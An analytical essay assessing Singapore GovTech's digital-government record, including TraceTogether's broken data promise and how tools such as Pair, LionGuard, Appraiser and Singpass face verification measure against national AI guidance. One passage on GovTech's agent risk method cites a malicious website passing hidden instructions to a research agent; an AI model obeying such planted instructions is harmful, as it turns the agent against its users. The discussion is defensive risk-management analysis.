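The team later added an emergency call button, because panicking callers often gave the wrong address. That is a good argument for releasing something simple and watching how people use it. The app's reach is harder to establish, because published counts of its volunteers vary from 26,000 in April 2018 to 300,000 that June and about 50,000 in 2021.

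Small trials are much worse at finding rare harms. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake for one person in 10,000. A cheap pilot with 500 people has only about a 5 percent chance of encountering the mistake, so it would probably look successful. If the government then offers the system to Singpass's 4.2 million users, about 420 of them will suffer the mistake.

Whitespace's published tests were user need and technical feasibility. Chan and Miller stress that GovTech's teams dealt with cybersecurity from the start of a project, but they describe no point at which someone had to estimate how badly the product could hurt a user. The Model Framework recommends making that estimate first when deciding how much human involvement a system needs. The obvious time to make it is when an agency adopts a prototype, because many more people will soon be exposed to the product.

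The technology inside a small product can change too. GovInsider's *Is it time to say goodbye to ‘Ask Jamie’?* reports that GovTech's chatbot team has since used language models from Google and Microsoft. A language model can produce an answer that no official has read, so a good record with the old question-matching system would be little reassurance.

### In-house skill

Chan's most persistent complaint was about outsourcing. Tech Wire Asia's *How do you digitize a government?* covers a 2020 Gartner symposium where he said that governments gave 95 to 98 percent of their technology work to industry, and that their project managers gradually turned into contract managers. Singapore had also come to rely on outsourcing after selling its engineering division in 1996. "We were just a buyer," he told GovInsider. He told CIO Australia that his own team had reached 700 people by early 2019.

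Chan and Miller argue that officials who can build systems are also better at buying them, because they can judge whether a vendor's design makes sense, costs too much or will be late. In the early projects, GovTech paired its programmers with the vendor's and kept the source code so that it could change the systems later without the vendor.

Data analysis also benefited. When Singapore's Circle Line had repeated signalling faults in 2016, three GovTech analysts plotted train identities, locations and times, and found that one train was disrupting the others.

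Although Chan was not talking about AI, this is his most useful contribution to the subject. Nearly everything in the voluntary guidance depends on competent people doing the work. An agency can ask a vendor for bias tests, but an official who doesn't understand the results will approve whatever the vendor supplies.

However, in-house skill is less useful when an agency rents access to a closed commercial language model, because its engineers can test the answers but can't inspect or repair the model itself. Skilled builders can also become attached to their own products, which is a reason to have outsiders test those too.

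### Data in Singapore

Chan presented the move to commercial cloud services as a series of steps with tighter controls at each one. GovTech started with public websites, since nobody objected to putting public information there. For systems holding citizens' data, it required that the data stay in Singapore, that connections to the government's own data centres be secure, and that every vendor meet a security baseline. More sensitive systems needed further protection. Chan considered misconfiguration the biggest security problem in the cloud.

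Chan said the rule on data location came from a concern about legal jurisdiction, not from paranoia. If the government kept data in Tokyo and something went wrong, it would be unclear whose law applied. If the data was in Singapore, a person could rely on Singapore law to sue the government over a privacy breach.

This is sensible, but the location of data doesn't fully determine who can access it. The government's cloud providers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can use legal orders to demand data that American providers control abroad. Singapore law also protects the citizen in Chan's example less than one might expect, because the country's main privacy statute exempts public agencies from most of its duties.

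Chan and Miller describe how the government controls its data by making one agency responsible for each set of records. The immigration authority holds the official addresses of citizens and permanent residents and passes changes to other agencies, while foreigners on work visas report theirs to the Ministry of Manpower. The government decided against storing most civilian data in one place, which would have attracted hackers. It also approved some common, lower-risk uses in advance. Before about 2018, a project team could wait up to a year for permission to use another agency's data, and the usual wait is now a few days.

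The Model Framework also matches the amount of checking to the risk. These controls govern which officials and systems can access the data, but a citizen may care more about what the government does with it afterwards.

### TraceTogether

TraceTogether, the government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app, tested most of these ideas. It used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other and was not an AI system. GovTech's engineers released the first version in four weeks, then designed a wearable token for people without suitable phones in under four weeks. Chan told OpenGov Asia he was amazed at how fast his teams worked. Chan and Miller use the app as their main example of agility and partly credit senior leaders, who allowed exceptions to standard procedures.

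In a letter defending TraceTogether, the Singaporean diplomat Bhatia (2021) wrote that the programme had cut the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than two.

Officials initially presented the app as a model of careful data handling as well. Yeong (2020), in *Keynote Speech by Deputy Commissioner, Mr Yeong Zee Kin*, called it a story about good accountability practices. But in a survey covered by South China Morning Post's *Why aren't Singapore residents using the TraceTogether contact tracing app?* (2020), 45 percent of respondents had heard of the app but not downloaded it, mainly because they did not want the government tracing their movements. This supports Chan's claim that people avoid technology they distrust, at least when they have a choice. The government later moved to require TraceTogether at some public places, such as malls. After that, usage could no longer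 measure trust.

The government had promised to use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. Siew (2021) pointed out in *TraceTogether debacle shows Singapore needs better data protection* that the Criminal Procedure Code had let the police demand "any document or other thing" all along, but that citizens had believed TraceTogether was an exception.

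Human Rights Watch accused the government of covertly exploiting the pandemic to deepen surveillance, according to Manila Bulletin's *Singapore admits police can access contact tracing data*. There is little evidence of a covert plan. The foreign minister said that, to his knowledge, the police had used the data once, in a murder investigation. The charge of a careless promise is much better supported, since SNDGO said "We acknowledge our error" in a statement quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Broken promises*, referring to its failure to tell people that the Code applied.

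Parliament debated a bill on 2 February. It limited police use of the data to investigations of serious offences and required agencies to stop collecting the data and delete it once the pandemic ended, Asia Times reported. The Workers' Party supported the bill as an improvement but preferred no police use at all, and the Progress Singapore Party opposed it, according to Techgoondu's *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good* (2021). Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, warned that confidence in technological tools and the institutions behind them "can be lost overnight", in a speech covered by Mothership (2021).

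Chan was in charge of GovTech's products throughout, though Kok Ping Soon received the official credit for contact tracing. Nothing public connects Chan to the decision about what to tell users. In their 2023 article, Chan and Miller call the privacy issues "very complex" but do not mention the police. They present TraceTogether as a success, and the broken promise was a large part of what the public remembered, so the omission matters even though an article about engineering capacity might reasonably skip a dispute over criminal procedure.

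None of the controls that Chan favoured would have caught the problem. The engineers were skilled and the app worked. A small pilot would not have revealed it either, because a few hundred testers were unlikely to include a murder suspect. Keeping the data under Singapore law did not help, because that law gave the police access. A lawyer needed to compare the promise to users with the Criminal Procedure Code, which was already in force when the project began, and could have done so within the same four weeks.

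## How GovTech's practice compares with the guidance

TraceTogether went wrong because nobody made one necessary check. Written guidance exists partly to prompt such checks, and GovTech has had far more of it since it started building AI tools for public officers. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) describes the Model Framework as a national standard for the public and private sectors, and the agency's own job as turning that standard into engineering practice. It is therefore fair to hold GovTech to the framework, even though it is not binding.

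Below, practice "matches" the guidance when GovTech or another agency does what the guidance recommends. It "lags" when a recommended step is missing, or when nobody outside the government can tell whether it happened. It "extends" the guidance when the government imposes a duty or builds a tool that the guidance doesn't require. We count unverifiable steps as lagging because citizens can't rely on checks they can't see, though this is harsh on any agency that does careful work in private.

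Chan left GovTech's management in early 2023, so he was not responsible for most of this work. The exception is Singpass face verification, which GovTech introduced in 2020.

### Pair and AIBots

GovTech's Open Government Products team built Pair, which in July 2023 was still a plugin on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Weng (2023), the director of SNDGO's National AI Office, wrote in the letter *Public service will manage risks of using AI* that the government had set data and security rules for such tools and that all officers remained responsible for their work. The government would be "extra careful" with language models in public-facing services.

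SNDGO later approved Pair for documents classified up to Restricted and Sensitive Normal, according to GovTech's *Pair*. Restricted concerns official secrecy, and Sensitive Normal concerns the harm a leak could do to people or businesses. Pair may not handle the higher grades on either scale. By comparison, officers could give ChatGPT only public data. The companies that supply Pair's models do not log what officers type, according to Open Government Products' *Empowering Singapore's public officers with AI*.

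The ban on logging depends largely on contracts. Teo (2024) told Parliament in *Regulations on Input Prompts for Large Language Models* that the government's agreements with AI companies covered non-retention of data and limited its use in training other models. The government also screened for sensitive data and showed officers visual reminders. Agencies could adapt open-source models for sensitive data but had to run them on government machines. MDDI (2026) confirmed in July 2026 that this approach still applied.

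The MP Gerald Giam had also asked which companies had signed non-disclosure agreements and how the government checked that they complied. Teo named no companies and referred only to "governance measures to enforce compliance". Outsiders therefore cannot verify that the companies comply. The rules on data still go beyond the guidance, because the Model Framework does not specify which grade of data a company may give to which model.

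Pair grew quickly. GovTech counted 50,409 users in 148 agencies on 24 March 2025. MDDI (2025) told Parliament that by November 2025 about 80 percent of the government's 150,000 officers, or roughly 120,000 people, had used Pair Chat. That figure would count anyone who had used it even once. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, Teo put regular users at about a third of officers. By August 2026, almost 70 percent of officers regularly used AI tools, including tools other than Pair, according to MDDI (2026).

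Pair's approval doesn't account for the harm a wrong answer could do, because a data classification measures only the harm a leak could do. Singapore General Hospital used Pair to build an assistant that helps doctors with guidelines on giving antibiotics around surgery. Those guidelines are hardly secret, but a mistake about them could injure a patient. Under the Model Framework, the hospital should begin by estimating that harm. It may well have done so, but Pair's data clearance doesn't show whether it did.

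AIBots, another government tool, makes the problem larger. Officers had used it to create more than 20,000 custom chatbots by November 2025, about one for every seven or eight officers. Many answer questions about human resources or procurement, where a mistake is usually just a nuisance. Others, according to Teo, help officers respond to the public. No central team could examine 20,000 bots closely, so someone has to choose which ones to examine. The government has not published how it chooses, and its practice lags behind the guidance on this point.

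### Drafting a reply to a resident

In May 2026, the MP Valerie Lee asked whether frontline officers used AI to write to residents, and with what safeguards. MDDI's brief reply (2026) has enough detail to follow one task through the Model Framework's four areas. Suppose an officer uses Pair to draft a letter explaining why someone did not qualify for financial help.

Internal governance mostly follows the guidance, which calls for clear roles and training. The officer is responsible for the letter even if Pair wrote most of it, and all officers have had to take an AI literacy course since October 2025. But this gives the officer a lot of responsibility. If Pair invents a plausible eligibility rule, the officer may be less able to spot the problem than the engineers who chose the model. The Generative AI Framework proposes dividing responsibility by control, which would give those engineers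 a share.

The level of human involvement also matches the guidance. No draft goes out until the officer sends it, which is the most cautious of the framework's three arrangements. This only works if the officer reads the draft properly, and automation bias is a particular danger for an officer with a long queue.

On operations, MDDI told Lee that the government rigorously assesses AI tools before officers use them, tests their safety and accuracy, and checks that they meet data security requirements. Those are the right steps, but MDDI gave no results and didn't say how accurate a tool must be. GovTech's practice lags the guidance here in that outsiders can't assess it.

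The clearest gap is in communication. PDPC advises disclosure, but MDDI's answer did not mention telling residents anything. Weng did better in 2023 by stating in a letter that Pair had helped to improve it.

An agency can reasonably not mention that it used a language model to draft a letter about opening hours, because an officer has reviewed the letter and taken responsibility for it, and nobody expects to be told about a spellchecker. Someone refused money has a stronger interest in knowing whether the stated reasons came from their case file or were text a language model made up.

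GovTech promises that people oversee every AI-assisted decision affecting citizens. The Model Framework would let an organisation leave people out of low-harm decisions, so agencies that keep this promise go further than the guidance. In August 2026 MDDI also said agencies "must" implement human oversight, though it left them to judge what was appropriate.

GovTech also promises that citizens can understand how AI-powered services reach decisions about them, which is harder to believe when those services use language models. A model can write a clear explanation of its answer that has little to do with how it produced the answer. An officer can still explain the decision from the rules and the case file, and that explanation is probably more useful.

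### The AI Government Cloud Cluster

SNDGO and Google Cloud launched the AI Government Cloud Cluster at the summit where Chan spoke. It gave agencies and researchers computing power and a library of ready-made models in a dedicated environment in Singapore. Chan was still GCDTO, but MDDI's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence Government Cloud Cluster* (2023) credits the two organisations and doesn't mention him. The Pair team was the first public-sector user and was exploring Google's models.

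The cluster's controls included limits on who could use a system, content moderation, and a way to improve a model using people's feedback. Developers could also trace the sources behind a model's output to look for bias. Agencies reached the cluster through GovTech's existing platform for commercial cloud services, which had security practices built in.

These controls match the guidance on data and operations, but SNDGO and Google described most of them as features that "can help" agencies, and an agency can leave a feature switched off. After tracing a source, someone still has to decide what would count as bias and look for it. The announcement was partly an advertisement for Google's products, so it is better evidence that agencies could use these controls than that they did.

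### LionGuard

GovTech's Responsible AI team provides the best evidence of the agency's own work on safety. Shaun Khoo co-led the team in 2024, according to Khoo's *about me*. One of the team's first projects was LionGuard, a filter that detects harmful text in Singlish, the local form of English that borrows from Chinese, Malay, Tamil and other languages. American filters tend to miss Singlish insults such as "Ceca", the abbreviation of a trade agreement with India that is also a slur against Indians.

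Foo and Khoo (2024), in *LionGuard*, collected 8.9 million comments from a local forum and Reddit, and selected 138,000, half of them from threads likely to contain abuse. They used three commercial language models to label each comment under seven categories of harm, such as hate, harassment and encouraging self-harm. They dropped a fourth, Llama 2, because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. They trained the filter on part of the data and tested it on comments from other threads.

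The main score measures how well a filter catches harmful text without flagging harmless text, with 1 being perfect. LionGuard scored 0.819, against 0.675 for OpenAI's filter, 0.588 for Google's Perspective and 0.459 for Meta's LlamaGuard. At the usual cut-off, LionGuard caught 81 percent of the harmful comments, while OpenAI's filter caught 56 percent. But 37 percent of the comments LionGuard flagged were harmless, compared with 26 percent for OpenAI's.

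The comparison favoured LionGuard, because the same three models had labelled both its training data and the test data. Foo and Khoo did check the models' labels by hiring 95 workers to label about 12,000 comments, with three workers on each. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe only 53 percent of the time. When the workers all agreed and the models all agreed, the two groups gave the same answer 94 percent of the time. This is reassuring about the models' labels on easy comments, but it is little evidence of their accuracy on hard ones.

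In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe the replacement, which also covers Chinese, Malay and, partially, Tamil. They compared it with six other companies' filters and the original LionGuard. On a Singlish benchmark that GovTech researchers helped build, it scored 88.1 out of 100, and the next best filter scored 69.6. Local training data was the main reason it performed well. A version trained only on Singaporean comments averaged 80.3, while one trained only on public English datasets averaged 45.3.

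LionGuard 2 was weakest in Tamil. It scored 66.6 on the Tamil version of the benchmark, below Google's 73.4 and its own predecessor's 69.1. Tamil is one of Singapore's four official languages, so an agency that relied on LionGuard 2 alone would give Tamil speakers worse protection than everyone else. Tan and colleagues reported this result and released the filter, so anyone can test it. They also acknowledged that it relies on an OpenAI model to convert text into numbers, so GovTech may have to retrain and retest it whenever OpenAI changes that model.

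GovTech went further than the guidance by building LionGuard, a filter for Singlish, and giving it away. The Generative AI Framework recommends filters and testing, but a company could follow it without building a Singlish filter or sharing one.

### Testing a tool for teachers

Appraiser drafts testimonials that students use to apply for university places and scholarships. Before wider trials, GovTech hired Resaro, an outside testing firm, to help test whether the tool treated students differently by sex or ethnicity. GovTech's *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials* describes the method. The testers invented student profiles that differed only in name, using eight names that each suggested a male or female student who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Eurasian. They had Appraiser write 3,520 testimonials and measured how positive and formal each one was. They also counted adjectives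 linked to gender stereotypes, such as words for leadership or concern for others.

The testers found no statistically significant differences by sex or ethnicity. GovTech concluded that Appraiser "does not produce biased testimonials", which is slightly stronger than the test supports. The test used eight names, apparently one for each combination of sex and ethnicity, so it shows little about how the tool handles other names. It also used identical achievements for every student, so it did not cover bias in teachers' notes. If a teacher describes boys as leaders and girls as helpful, Appraiser will carry those descriptions into the testimonials.

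The team also found that a small proportion of drafts contained invented traits. GovTech expected teachers to catch these, which is plausible if they know the student well. *Resaro's Bias Audit*, a summary on a British government website, reports that later changes to the product addressed the problem. It also recommends repeating such audits regularly, because the underlying model and the students will change.

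GovTech's check for bias matches the Model Framework, and its use of an outside firm before release goes further. GovTech then turned the exercise into advice for other developers in *Fairness Testing in GenAI*, and its public *Responsible AI Benchmark* now runs a similar test on a range of models. The benchmark also tests whether models decline to answer questions on Singapore policy when the documents provided don't contain the answer.

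### Guardrails and AI agents

GovTech has since packaged much of this work for other agencies. Its AI Guardian platform includes Litmus, which tests an application before launch, and Sentinel, which screens text going into and out of a model. In April 2026 GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, described a service that gives agencies access to approved commercial models with Sentinel built in, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. This is better than the cloud cluster's optional features, because teams get the protection without having to ask for it.

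GovTech also set out a method for managing the risks of AI agents in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a month before IMDA launched the national framework. A team lists what its agent can do, such as search the internet, run code or make payments, and looks up the known risks of each ability. It then rates each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and applies controls to those above a threshold. Some basic controls are mandatory, while others are only for high-risk systems.

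One example is a hypothetical research assistant that searches the web. Of 38 possible risks, 10 pass the thresholds, and these lead to 17 controls. The risk of a malicious website passing hidden instructions to the agent scores four for impact and five for likelihood, so it is one of the 10.

A risk has to pass both thresholds to stay on the list. The imaginary company set them at three for impact and four for likelihood, so a catastrophic failure with a likelihood of three would be dropped. A cautious organisation can choose lower thresholds, but the method, like the Model Framework's grid and Chan's small trials, can still miss rare, severe harm. Khoo and colleagues also left testing whether the controls reduce harm in practice to future work.

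The method still extends the guidance by linking specific risks to specific technical fixes. IMDA's framework has its own strengths. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the framework recommends backing up human approval with automated monitoring, because people get tired.

The government is still working out how far to trust AI agents. Goh wants to give every public officer one as an assistant, and GovTech has issued a government-wide security standard for agents. In October 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government was running trials and strengthening its frameworks (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). A month later the authorities warned the public not to give personal agents the "same broad access" they would give a human assistant (CNA, *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from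 personal AI agents*, 2026). The same advice applies to agents in government offices, which handle other people's information.

### Singpass face verification

Face verification is the hardest case to judge. In 2020 GovTech added it to Singpass, which at the time gave users access to more than 400 public and private services. Users scan their face with a phone, computer or kiosk, and the system compares the scan with the image the government holds of them. Chan was then in charge of GovTech's products, but Kwok Quek Sin, the senior director for national digital identity, explained this one.

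GovTech defended facial verification as different from surveillance. A surveillance camera can pick a face out of a crowd without the person knowing, whereas Singpass checks whether one person is who they claim to be. In SoyaCincau's *Singapore will be first to use facial verification to check national identity* (2020), Kwok said the basic requirement was the individual's consent and awareness. A spokeswoman told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2020) that the scan was an alternative to other methods. Cities Today reported that the government kept the scans for 30 days and that businesses received only a score for how well the face matched.

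Logging in to a tax account with a face scan is different from being watched in the street, but that difference doesn't resolve the critics' main objection, which is about consent. Ioannis Kouvakas of the campaign group Privacy International argued that consent "does not work" when one side has much more power, as a state has over its citizens. People can leave a bank that wants to scan their face, but they have no alternative to the tax office.

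The strength of that objection depends on the alternatives, which are fairly good. People can register for Singpass with a face scan or a PIN sent by post, and the face scan is one of the ways they can choose to confirm their identity when logging in. Since September 2026, both iPhone and Android users have also been able to log in with a passkey, a credential stored on their device, according to AsiaOne's *Singpass passkeys extended to Android users from Sept 9* (2026). However, HL Bank's *Singpass FAQs* warns that Singpass may prompt users for a face scan when they log in on a new device, even after they have used another method. This is a sensible defence against stolen passwords, but someone who agrees because they need to get into their account has little choice.

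Consent to a scan also does not cover the database behind it. The government held the images before anyone used face verification, and a person who declines every scan is still in the database. In Inquirer News' *Singapore's world-first face scan plan sparks privacy fears*, the journalist Kirsten Han asked whether people would oneday discover that the police had their face data. Something very similar happened with TraceTogether, and the law Parliament passed afterwards protected only contact-tracing data.

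Face verification matches the guidance on telling people about the technology and offering an alternative. It falls short on assurance about later uses, which a published and binding limit would provide better than another explanation of consent. Haines and Stevens (2020), in *Governed by tech*, wanted citizens to assess such technologies as part of building them into public life. Singapore's guidance omits this, so GovTech can't be said to fall short of the guidance there.

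### What outsiders can check

The public can read a fair number of the rules, including IM8's control catalogue and GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook*, which explains to government developers how to test a system and add guardrails. The playbook covers technical matters and refers readers to MDDI circulars for the wider rules on language models. A citizen can therefore learn how an agency should test a chatbot, but can't easily find out whether a particular agency did so.

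GovTech has published detailed test results for LionGuard and Appraiser, including unflattering findings. Pair, which far more officers use, has a published satisfaction score of 4.2 out of 5 but no comparable report on accuracy. Publishing one would be an easy improvement, since MDDI says the government already does the testing.

The number of government AI systems is unknown. When the MP Saktiandi Supaat asked in August 2026 how many agencies had deployed generative AI, MDDI replied that a simple count of systems would not be a meaningful measure of progress. That is true, but a list would still help people find out which systems affect them.

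Incident reporting is better for security than for AI. GovTech pays outside hackers to report flaws in government systems, and they have found more than 1,000 since 2018. There appears to be no public record of AI failures such as a chatbot giving someone the wrong rule about their pension. On this point the government lags behind its own advice to companies on reporting serious incidents.

People who want to appeal mostly have to use the ordinary routes, such as writing to the agency or their MP, which can work well when they know what went wrong. GovTech and the Public Service Division have at least kept a human alternative to the information chatbot they opened to public testing in August 2026. The chatbot does not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026), so people can call to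 ask about a strange answer. But a person who gets a strange letter from an officer may never learn that AI was involved, and so would not know to ask for a check.
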